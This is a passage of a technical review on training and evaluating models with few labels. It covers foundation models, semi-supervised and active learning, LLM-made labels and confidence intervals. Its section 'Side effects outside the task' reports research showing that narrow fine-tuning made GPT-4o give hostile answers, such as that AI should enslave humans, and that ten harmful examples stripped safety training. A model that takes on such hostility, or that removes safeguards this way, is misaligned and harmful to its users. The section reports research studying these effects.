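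Independent tests on medical data are less favourable. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve conventional methods on twelve tasks. TabPFN-2.5 beat the best of them on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUROC. The researchers picked the best competitor by its test score, which gives the conventional methods a small advantage from luck. Their datasets ranged from 788 to 139,528 patients, so few were small. On 12 small and medium-sized sets of health records, *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-type models ranked high without tuning, although tree models remained competitive.

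The best evidence here for fewer than 100 labels comes from a study of crowds. *When Does Small Data Work?* (AlOtaibi, Eltahir and AlSubaie, 2026) used recordings of pedestrians as a stand-in for pilgrims at Mecca. One task was to judge from people's speed and direction whether a crowd was sparse, medium or dense. With 16 labels, TabPFN-3 had a macro-F1 of 0.588 and tuned CatBoost had 0.556. The scores were 0.648 and 0.615 with 64 labels, and 0.665 and 0.637 with 256, so TabPFN-3 did better with 64 labels than CatBoost did with 256.

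On a second task, recognising bottlenecks and opposing streams, the two were too close to separate at these sizes, and tuned boosting was better by 0.022 with all the data. The third task was to estimate pilgrims' tiredness from wearable sensors. A model trained on the true labels scored 0.133 and one trained on shuffled labels scored 0.131, which suggests that the measurements contained little or no signal about tiredness, a lack that pretraining cannot make up for.

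Good ranking does not guarantee reliable probabilities either. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and decided in advance how to judge the results. TabPFN-3.5 was as well calibrated as a penalised logistic regression in 44 of 48 scenarios and better in the other four, which each had 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six patients with the event.

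Even with 3,000 patients, both methods often failed to meet a basic standard of calibration. They met it in 63% to 83% of simulated samples when 10% or 30% of patients had the event, but in only 35% to 50% when 3% did. Pretraining helped most where data were scarcest, but six events were still too few.

### A thousand examples for a reasoning model

Some striking results with small datasets come from language models that solve mathematical problems. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. They chose the questions for difficulty, variety and quality. Their model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition problems.

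Part of the gain came from a trick used while the model was running. When it was about to finish, the program added the word "Wait", which made it continue and sometimes correct a mistake. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 50% to 57%. The contest has 30 problems, so this is two more correct answers, which could easily be luck.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *LIMO* with 817 examples. After training on them, the same Qwen model reached 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. An older Qwen model of the same size, trained on the same examples, reached only about 10% on AIME, so the difference must come from what the two models had learned before this training.

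*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from s1 that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. This is plausible because even at 5,000 word fragments each, 1,000 examples total only 5 million fragments, while Alibaba reports pretraining the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion. Fine-tuning mainly taught the model to write long, careful solutions using mathematics already covered in pretraining.

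The examples also contained more information than 1,000 human labels would. Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning for s1, and the researchers replaced it with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 for a later version, s1.1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). A set of 1,000 examples would probably help much less with a skill that neither the base model nor any stronger model has.

### Data unlike the pretraining data

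Pretrained features are less useful when the new data look different from the pretraining data. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs with networks trained from scratch on photographs of the retina. With 5,000 training images, pretraining raised the AUROC of a large standard network by about two points. Much smaller networks hardly gained, and did almost as well as the large one. Newer networks pretrained on far more varied images start with more useful features, but the skin-disease classifiers described earlier still gained from hundreds of images per category.

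A linear probe takes little compute to train and can help show whether a pretrained network's frozen features suit a task. If the probe's accuracy stops rising as labels are added and remains too low, the features probably lack something the task needs, and the team should try adapters or another pretrained network before collecting more labels.

### Test items that the model has already seen

Pretraining can also inflate measured accuracy. If the test items were on the internet when a company collected its pretraining data, a model may answer them from memory. Suppose a model is right on 60% of new items and has memorised a fifth of the test set. Its measured accuracy will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. A larger test set from the same source will narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate at 68%.

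The MATH scores of s1 and LIMO are hard to trust because their base model may have memorized test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave a Qwen2.5 mathematics model the first 60% of each problem in a MATH test set, and it reproduced the rest word for word for more than half of them. It could not complete any problems published after its release this way. The model they tested is a smaller relative of the one behind s1 and LIMO, so the result does not show how much of their scores came from memory. Memorization also does not explain why the older Qwen model failed when trained on the same examples, unless that model had seen fewer of the test problems.

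TabPFN is pretrained on synthetic tables that contain no real data, so benchmark data can't leak into its training directly. Time-series forecasting models usually learn from real records, and Prior Labs cites leakage rates of 10% and 28% on one benchmark for two of them. Benchmarks can still influence synthetic pretraining indirectly, because developers adjust their tables after seeing where a model does badly on public benchmarks, as Prior Labs did with grouped data, and then report results on the same benchmarks.

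A team that labels its own unpublished material is largely safe from contamination. Material from the web carries some risk even with new labels, since the pretraining data may include that material and what others wrote about it.

### Side effects outside the task

Fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset can change how a language model behaves on subjects the dataset never mentions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

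Fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not produce the effect when the users in the examples had requested the code for a lesson on security, so the code alone was not the cause. The model plausibly picked up a general trait, such as willingness to harm the user, which fitted the examples as well as the narrow habit of writing insecure code did. D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic model had a similar problem, because early case counts were not enough to separate its two unknowns.

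Using fewer examples in fine-tuning reduces the resulting misalignment but does not reliably prevent harm. Betley and colleagues found that models trained for the same number of steps on fewer distinct examples became less misaligned. But in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid most of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, with only ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safety training, though less.

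Using a small adapter does not prevent emergent misalignment either. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training on bad medical advice with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. With other settings, up to 40% of answers were misaligned. The damage seems easier to reverse than to predict. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

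Fine-tuning a language model can change how it answers questions unrelated to the task. Test items from the task will not reveal such a change, because the model may perform the task perfectly. A team can check for it by asking the model the same unrelated questions before and after training and comparing the answers. A linear probe avoids the problem because it leaves the pretrained network unchanged.

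## Can unlabelled data, chosen examples or machine-made labels stand in for human labels?

A project with 500 labelled examples often has thousands of similar unlabelled items. It can let a model label them, ask people to label only the most useful ones, or get labels from rules or a language model. Each method can reduce the human labelling needed for training, but people still need to label the test set and usually some other items.

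### Training on a model's own guesses

Semi-supervised learning means training on labelled and unlabelled items together. In its simplest form, pseudo-labelling, a network learns from the few labelled items and then predicts the categories of the unlabelled ones. The network then trains on its high-confidence predictions as if they were true labels.

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) makes two copies of each unlabelled image, one slightly shifted or flipped and one heavily distorted. If the network gives a category a probability of at least 0.95 on the mild copy, FixMatch trains it to give the same answer on the distorted copy. Otherwise it skips the image for now. With 40 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, four per category, and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones, FixMatch averaged 88.6% accuracy. Brigato and Iocchi's networks reached 32.5% with 100 labels and no unlabelled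 images.

Early mistakes can feed back into training. Suppose all the labelled photographs of dogs show them indoors, and the network labels a dog on grass as a horse with a probability of 0.96. If the cut-off is 0.95, the program then trains on "horse" as the correct answer. Other dogs on grass, which the network had called horses with a probability of 0.9, now pass the cut-off too. This cut-off would keep the share of wrong pseudo-labels below 5% if the network were well calibrated, but networks trained on few examples are often overconfident.

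In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 and tested two remedies. With 500 labels among 45,000 images, a random batch of 100 contains about one true label, so the network learns almost entirely from its own predictions. The first remedy was to put at least 16 labelled images in every batch. The second was mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and makes the network less confident. The table gives the error on validation images.

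| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With at least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Training on the labels alone gave test errors of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000, so plain pseudo-labelling helped when labels were fairly plentiful and probably did harm when they were scarce. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. With 500 labels, the combination that gave an error of 13.7% in one network gave 29.5% in another standard type, until the researchers added dropout and more augmentation. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that the problem grows as labels become fewer, and that more accurate pseudo-labels at the start of training reduce it.

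### Tuning on labels that a real project would not have

Arazo and colleagues studied their settings on 5,000 validation labels, ten times the 500 they trained on. Oliver, Odena and colleagues had already criticised this practice in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018). Many papers trained on 1,000 labels from a standard collection of house-number photographs but tuned their methods on about 7,000 others, whereas a real project with 8,000 labels would use most of them for training.

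The large validation sets gave the methods an unrealistic advantage. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes more than 18,000 examples, and the methods often differed by a point or less. Oliver and colleagues also measured the same trained models on ten separate validation sets of each size. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 images per set but not with 100, even when they compared the methods on the same images.

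Oliver and colleagues also found that earlier papers had compared semi-supervised methods with weak alternatives, as Brigato and colleagues later found for specialised small-data methods. One paper had reported that its method cut the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.9% to 12.4%. When Oliver and colleagues gave the method and training on labels alone the same tuning budget, the method cut the error only from 20.3% to 16.4%. Fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet, without any unlabelled images, gave an error of 12.1%, lower than every semi-supervised method they tried. In another experiment, on recognising six kinds of animal, adding unlabelled photographs from other categories could make a model worse than using no unlabelled photographs.

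Later work has only partly corrected the validation problem, which was still widespread in 2023 according to *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*. One large benchmark had tuned its models on 23,640 labels and trained them on 80 or 400. The 2023 comparison trained on 400 to 1,660 images and never used a validation set larger than the training set, and tuning still worked, as noted earlier. The gains from unlabelled data over the best model trained on labels alone varied a great deal. The table shows them in points of balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight.

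| Method | Bowel tissue | Kidney cells | Heart ultrasound | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | +12.4 | +3.7 | −0.2 | +5.7 |
| FixMatch | +9.3 | +2.9 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| Plain pseudo-labelling | +0.6 | −1.4 | −4.4 | −3.2 |

MixMatch, which averages the network's predictions over several altered copies of an image and also uses mixup, was the only method that never did much worse than training on the labelled images alone. But it needed tuning, because its glaucoma score fell from 77.1% to 61.8% with settings borrowed from the kidney images, and its training broke down with settings from CIFAR-10. On the heart images, most methods did worse than using only the labelled data. The 353,500 unlabelled heart images included views outside the four categories, a mismatch much like the one Oliver and colleagues had created on purpose.

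Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, compared four semi-supervised methods with adapters trained on the labels alone, using two large pretrained networks and 1 to 80 labels per category. They tuned hyperparameters without any validation labels, using measures such as how cleanly a model's features fall into clusters. With one network, the adapters averaged 56.0% accuracy and the semi-supervised methods averaged 47.6% to 50.2%. With the other, two of the semi-supervised methods did better than the adapters and two did worse.

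Unlabelled images helped when the pseudo-labels came from several models. The researchers fine-tuned two differently pretrained networks, each with two kinds of adapter, combined the four models' votes on each unlabelled image, and trained a fresh copy on the combined labels. This raised the averages from 56.0% to 61.2% and from 55.7% to 60.5%. Training on pseudo-labels from a single model gave worse results than using none. Models with different pretraining make different mistakes, so one model's confident error is less likely to become the label.

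For a small project, fine-tuning a pretrained network on the labelled data alone is therefore the baseline for judging other methods. A team that adds unlabelled data still needs human labels for every category, preferably from a random sample of the same pool. Tuning the method on labels also requires a validation set, which may have to be as large as the training set. The team needs a separate test set as well, because a model can agree with its own pseudo-labels even when they are wrong.

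### Letting the model choose what people label

In active learning, people still provide the labels, but the current model is used to choose which items they label. In uncertainty sampling, the most common form, people label a small starting set and a program trains a model on it. The program then runs the model on every unlabelled item and scores each prediction by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each category. With two categories, the score is 0.69 when the model gives each of them 50%, and 0.33 when it gives one of them 90%. People label the highest-scoring items, the program retrains the model, and the cycle repeats. The reasoning is that the model learns little from a label it could already predict.

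With only a few dozen labels, this can do worse than choosing at random, because the model can be confident about examples it gets wrong. Suppose a tenth of the comments in a pool, both hostile and harmless, use slang that is missing from the starting set, and the model confidently calls all of them harmless. Their entropy is low, so the program never selects them. A random batch of 50 comments would include about five, with a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of including none. The highest-scoring items may also be near-copies of one another, so that the model learns little more from 50 labels than from five. Other items score highly because they have no clear answer, and people label those inconsistently. These problems shrink as the model improves, but a small project may run out of labels first.

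Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared active learning with random choice for detecting hostility towards immigrants in comments under the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. A language model narrowed 277,902 comments down to 25,974 about immigration, and six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of those. Three or six people labelled each of the 1,200 comments used for evaluation. One person labelled each of the other 3,800, which formed the training pool. The researchers simulated active learning by revealing the pool's labels on request. They started with 30 comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, using four pretrained networks and ten random seeds.

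When people supplied the labels, uncertainty sampling did slightly better than random choice, with an average macro-F1 over all rounds of 0.658 against 0.647. After the last round, with 530 human labels, its lead ranged from 0.002 to 0.026 depending on the network. Two methods that also aim for a varied selection tended to do worse than random choice. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that no selection method reliably beat random sampling. This is fair, although uncertainty sampling's small lead was fairly consistent.

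The language model's filter probably removed much of the benefit that active learning could have had. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, judged 5,651 of the filtered comments hostile, which is 22% of them but only about 2% of the whole collection. A random batch of 50 would therefore contain about 11 hostile comments after filtering and one before. Finding rare cases is one of the main reasons to use active learning, and the filter had already made hostile comments much less rare. Active learning might still help more on an unfiltered pool.

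Items chosen by active learning cannot also serve as a test set, because the program chose them for being hard. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and a fifth of the pool is hard. Its true accuracy is 88%, but if four fifths of the chosen set is hard, its measured accuracy is 67%. The set is also biased against the model used to choose it, because it contains the items that model is weakest on, not necessarily the ones other models are weakest on. If the program had drawn each item at random with a known probability, dividing each result by that probability would correct the average. But if it takes the 50 highest-scoring items, the rest have no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that.

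Active learning therefore needs a labelled starting set, preferably a random one, and a label for every item it selects. It also needs a random test set, which the team should set aside before the first round.

### Labels from rules

Weak supervision replaces human labels with rough labels from several simple rules. For film reviews, one rule might label a review "positive" if it contains the word "great" and otherwise leave it unlabelled, while another might label it "negative" if it contains a word from a list of insults. A program combines these rough labels into a probability for each item's label, and the team trains the model on the items whose labels are most probable.

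The combined probability is reliable only if the assumptions about how the rules relate to one another are right. If three rules are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, and the two categories are equally common, then a label on which all three agree is right 98.5% of the time (0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³)). If the rules respond to the same words, they are nearly the same rule, and the label is right only about 80% of the time. A calculation that assumes independence would still give that label a probability of 98.5%, so a cut-off of 90% would accept such labels even though about a fifth of them are wrong.

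*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that does not assume independence. It considers every set of label probabilities consistent with what the team knows about the rules, such as their estimated error rates, to find the lowest and highest share of any group of items that could have a given label. An interval of 0.5 to 0.7 for a group rated above 0.9 would be a reason not to use those labels. These bounds are guaranteed only if the margins around the estimated error rates contain the true values. The team can estimate each rule's error rate by having people label a random sample of the items that rule labels. The team still needs a human-labelled test set, because a model trained on the rules' labels can learn their mistakes.

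### Labels from a language model

A language model can label a whole collection from a written description of the categories. Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the same two questions as the crowdworkers: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. They trained the same small classifiers on human or machine labels and tested them on the human gold set. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over ten seeds, for the four pretrained networks.

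| Training labels | Number | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, random choice | 530 | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| Human, uncertainty sampling | 530 | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| Human | 3,800 | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
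| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | Own hardware | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on the same number of crowdworkers' labels, or better. With 24,774 labels, GPT-5.2's labels gave better results than the crowdworkers' on three of the four networks, while Qwen3.5's were roughly level. Asking GPT-5.2 for a single overall judgement raised the share of comments it labelled hostile from 22% to 30%, and classifiers trained on 3,800 of those labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower.

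The cost advantage of machine-made labels is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. Hakimi and colleagues divided the cost of the human study equally among the comments, although each gold comment took three or six judgements and each training comment only one. If the cost is divided by judgement instead, the human training labels cost about $190, roughly seven times as much as GPT-5.2's larger set.

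The design may also favour GPT-5.2. The researchers used its single-question labels to pick the 5,000 comments for human labelling, so the gold set is not a random sample of the pool. Each human training label came from one crowdworker, on a task where people often disagree. The researchers did not use Qwen3.5 to pick the comments, so its more modest result may better indicate how another language model would perform.

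The overall scores also don't show some differences in the errors. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A team that sends low-confidence cases to people for checking would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors from classifiers trained on either model's labels. GPT-5.2 also labelled comments about border control as hostile more often than the crowdworkers did, by 49 percentage points. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much, but a classifier meant for that subject would learn the error, and more labels from the same model would repeat it.

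Even the classifiers trained on machine labels needed human labels. The researchers used 180 of the 1,200 gold comments to decide when to stop training and the other 1,020 for the final test. Labelling the gold set took 4,350 human judgements, more than the 3,800 behind the human training labels that the language models replaced. A random sample of human labels can also correct an overall figure computed from machine labels, such as the share of hostile comments. In simulations in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), human labels for a tenth of the items removed nearly all of an error that otherwise reached 0.30.

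### People who see the model's answer first

Many teams have people review a model's labels to combine speed with human judgement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main material was 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, which people sorted using 20 labels written by community partners. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as text, as text marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted in the form.

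Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. With suggestions, it chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the form presented them. People took longer with suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They reported more confidence in their answers. The number of quotes labelled as coming from people who based their vaccine decision on data rose from 4 to 19, which would change what a reader concluded about the community.

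Models scored much higher when the annotators had seen their suggestions. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its own. Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Some of the increase may reflect better labels, since a suggestion can remind a tired annotator of a label that fits. But the experiment cannot separate this from annotators deferring to the model, and in either case the model's suggestions influenced the labels used to evaluate it.

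The annotators were crowdworkers with no tie to the conversations. Schroeder and colleagues note that community members or experts might resist the suggestions more, but this was not tested. Until it is, the safe procedure is to collect test labels from people who have not seen any model's answer, and to use reviewed suggestions only for training. Agreement between annotators is no safeguard, because the same suggestions bias them all in the same direction. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on 38% when the form highlighted them.

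### Examples written by a model

A language model can also write the examples themselves. A team might ask it for 200 hostile comments and 200 harmless ones and train a classifier on the result. Synthetic data has worked well in some of the cases described earlier. TabPFN learned from generated tables, and s1 trained on reasoning produced by stronger models.

Generated examples carry more risk than machine labels on real items. When a model labels real comments, only the labels are in doubt, because the comments keep the variety and mix of the real source. Comments written by the model instead reflect the patterns it has learned for hostile comments. If those patterns don't include irony or local slang, generating 4,000 comments rather than 400 won't add them. Schroeder and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on generated data did worse the more subjective the task was. Labels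 that depend on a community's own judgement are therefore among the least promising uses of generated data.

A high score on generated test items shows only that the classifier's predictions match the labels from the model that generated them. A team that trains on synthetic examples needs a test set of real items with human labels. It should also have people read a random sample of the synthetic examples to check that they fit their labels.

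## How far off can a performance figure from a small test set be?

Small projects can rarely afford to have people label more than a few hundred test items, and a score from 50 or 100 items can easily be 10 percentage points away from a model's true accuracy by chance alone. Choosing the best of several models by their test scores, or letting test items influence training, adds further error that nearly always makes the score too high.

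### An interval for accuracy

The earlier formula for the typical error, √(p(1 − p)/n), requires the true accuracy p. A team knows only the accuracy it measured, p̂, and has to work backwards. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every true accuracy p that lies within 1.96 typical errors of the measured one:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

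(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The table shows the result for a model that got 80% of its test items right.

| Test items | Correct | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74–85% |
| 500 | 400 | 76–83% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77–82% |

A model that scores 80% on a 50-item test set could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many items.

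A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable at high scores. If a model gets all 20 test items right, the approximation gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

### Measures that need more items

Accuracy is one of the easier measures to estimate precisely. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared several kinds of interval on 12 medical image classification tasks, with 19 models for each. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of test sets of each size from it and counted how often an interval contained the true value.

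The percentile bootstrap, one of the methods tested, works for any measure. It draws items from the test set at random, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, and computes the score on that set. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. With 10 test items, the bootstrap interval contained the true accuracy about 91% of the time and the Wilson interval close to 95%. Above 25 items the difference hardly mattered. Although the intervals from 10 items usually contained the true accuracy, they were about 50 percentage points wide, which made them nearly useless.

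A classification study typically needed about 250 images to get a confidence interval 10 points wide. For an interval 5 points wide, balanced accuracy needed about 1,000 images, and 1,000 were not enough for AUROC. Segmentation, in which a model outlines a region such as a tumour, needed only about 50 images for an interval of 10 points and 250 for one of 5. An outline is scored by how much it overlaps the correct one, whereas a classification is simply right or wrong, so each classified image gives less information.

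Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 need more test items because they average over the categories, and the rarest category may have very few. If 10 of 100 test items belong to a rare category and the model finds 8 of them, the Wilson interval for its success on that category runs from 49% to 94%, which makes the average more uncertain too. Unequal category sizes can also make the intervals unreliable. With 50 test images, every case in which the bootstrap interval for accuracy did unusually badly came from an unbalanced dataset. All these intervals also assume that test items are independent, so they would be too narrow if the test set included several images of one patient.

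### The best of twenty models

Suppose a team tests 20 models on the same 50 items, and every model has a true accuracy of 70%. Each score has a typical error of 6.5 points. If the models make independent errors, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 82% on average, though the model that gets it is no better than the rest.

A Wilson interval around the winner's score does not correct for choosing the best of several models, because the formula assumes that the team tested only one. The interval lies entirely above 70% when a model gets at least 42 of the 50 items right. That happens about 2% of the time for a model chosen in advance and 31% of the time for the best of 20.

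Real models tend to fail on the same difficult items, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the expected winning score falls to about 78%. A larger test set also reduces it. With 1,000 items and independent errors, the expected winning score would be about 73%.

In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) used brain scans of one person looking at pictures of faces or places, and swapped the two labels in every other scanning session. The scans should then no longer have predicted the labels, and every classifier should have scored about 50%. He ran almost 50 standard variations of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions they reached 57%, and with four they reached 71%. A researcher who tried every variation on four sessions and reported only the best score would have published 71% accuracy on a task with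 no signal. Scans from the same session resemble one another, so there were fewer independent items than scans, as is common in small projects.

### Cross-validation and its error bars

With 100 labelled examples, the five-fold cross-validation described earlier gives 100 test predictions, compared with 20 from a single held-out fifth. The average score describes how well the training procedure does with 80 examples. The team trains the final model on all 100, so it is usually slightly better.

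Many researchers calculate an error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds. This formula is for independent measurements, and the fold scores are not independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, and each example used to test one model is also used to train the other four. With repeated random splitting, the same example can also appear in many test sets.

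*Crossing the Validation Crisis* sets out how this affects the average of K random splits. If σ² is the variance of the score from a single split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits, the variance of the average is

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K.

As the number of splits grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches τ. Nadeau and Bengio approximate τ as σ² times the share of the data held out for testing, which is 0.2σ² for an 80:20 split.

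The covariance τ can't be estimated from the spread between splits, because whatever the splits have in common moves all their scores together. The spread estimates only σ² − τ. With 50 splits at 80:20, the approximation gives τ = 0.2σ², so the usual calculation puts the variance of the mean score at 0.8σ²/50 = 0.016σ², while the approximation puts it at 0.216σ². The error bar is therefore about 27% of its proper length.

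Varoquaux measured the shortfall in a simulation. He generated two categories of artificial data, trained a linear classifier with a true accuracy of about 75%, and compared its cross-validated score with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases, repeating this 1,000 times. The table compares the error bar from the spread between folds with the actual error, both as 90% ranges in percentage points. Leave-one-out is cross-validation with a single test item in each fold.

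| Items | Leave-one-out: from the folds | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 random splits: from the splits | 50 random splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

Across all sizes, the error bars from 50 splits were 26% as long as they should have been, almost exactly what the approximation predicts. For leave-one-out, the approximation predicts 71%, and Varoquaux measured 73%. *Validating the validation*, a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of molecules, adapts his simulation to AUROC and also concludes that cross-validation understates the error.

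The same approximation gives a correction. If s² is the variance of the scores across K splits, the variance of their average is roughly s²(1/K + test size/training size), instead of s²/K. For 50 splits at 80:20, this makes the error bar 3.7 times as long. In the simulation with 100 items, the error bar grows from ±2.0 to ±7.4, close to the actual ±8.1. The correction is rough, and no simple formula based on the test losses gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in every case.

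Most of the error came from the choice of test items, not from unstable training. When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with an ideal one, built from the known process that generated the data, the errors were about the same size. Errors on real brain scans were also around 10 points.

Averaging over more splits makes a performance estimate more precise, up to a limit that depends on the training method. In the simulations of *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, 200 splits with a fifth of the data held out each time were used. For ridge regression, a stable method, the average was as precise as a result from a single test set about 5 times as large, which is the precision a team would get from testing one fixed model once on every item. For a small neural network, it was as precise as a result from a test set 10 times as large, because the models trained on different splits make different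 mistakes, which averaging evens out.

After three splits, a team can estimate whether more are worthwhile. It computes the correlation between two models' losses on the items that both their splits held out, then multiplies it by the share of data held out in each split to get ω. Using K splits is then equivalent to having a test set roughly K/(1 + (K − 1)ω) times as large. If each split holds out 20% of the data, 20 splits are equivalent to a test set 4.2 times as large when the correlation is 1, and 6.9 times as large when it is 0.5. The estimate needs more than about 20 labels to be reliable.

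### Nested cross-validation

If a team uses ordinary cross-validation to pick the best of 20 settings and then reports the winner's cross-validated score, that score tends to be too high. Nested cross-validation avoids this bias by repeating the selection within each fold's training data. With five folds, the team holds out each fold in turn, compares the 20 settings by cross-validation on the other four, retrains the winner on all four, and tests it on the held-out fold. The team then reports the average of the five test scores.

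1. The team divides its labelled items into five parts and sets one aside.
2. On the other four parts, it runs a separate five-fold cross-validation for each of the 20 settings and picks the setting with the best average.
3. It trains a model with that setting on all four parts and measures it on the part it set aside.
4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 with each part set aside in turn, and averages the five scores.
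5. To get a model to use, it repeats the choice in step 2 on all the data and trains on everything. The average from step 4 is the estimate to report for this model.

This takes 505 training runs before the final model, which is very little compute for a linear probe but a lot for full fine-tuning. The five rounds may pick different settings, which is fine because the average describes the whole procedure, including the times it picks bad settings.

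Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested validation methods on random numbers. They gave each artificial person 50 random features and one of two labels, so no classifier could really do better than 50%. They then picked the 10 features that looked most useful, tuned a classifier and measured its accuracy, using samples of 20 to 1,000 people and 50 runs at each size. When they chose the features and settings on all the data before running cross-validation, the measured accuracy was well above 50%. The excess was largest in small samples but still visible with 1,000 people. Nested cross-validation and a single untouched test set both gave about 50% at every size.

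Selecting features on all the data caused most of the overestimate of performance. Among 50 random features, a few will differ between the two groups by chance, and those chance differences are partly in the people who later serve as test cases. Tuning on all the data inflated performance much less, but these classifiers depended heavily on feature selection. Deep learning teams rarely select features this way and make many other choices, such as when to stop training or how strongly to augment the data, so tuning could matter more for them.

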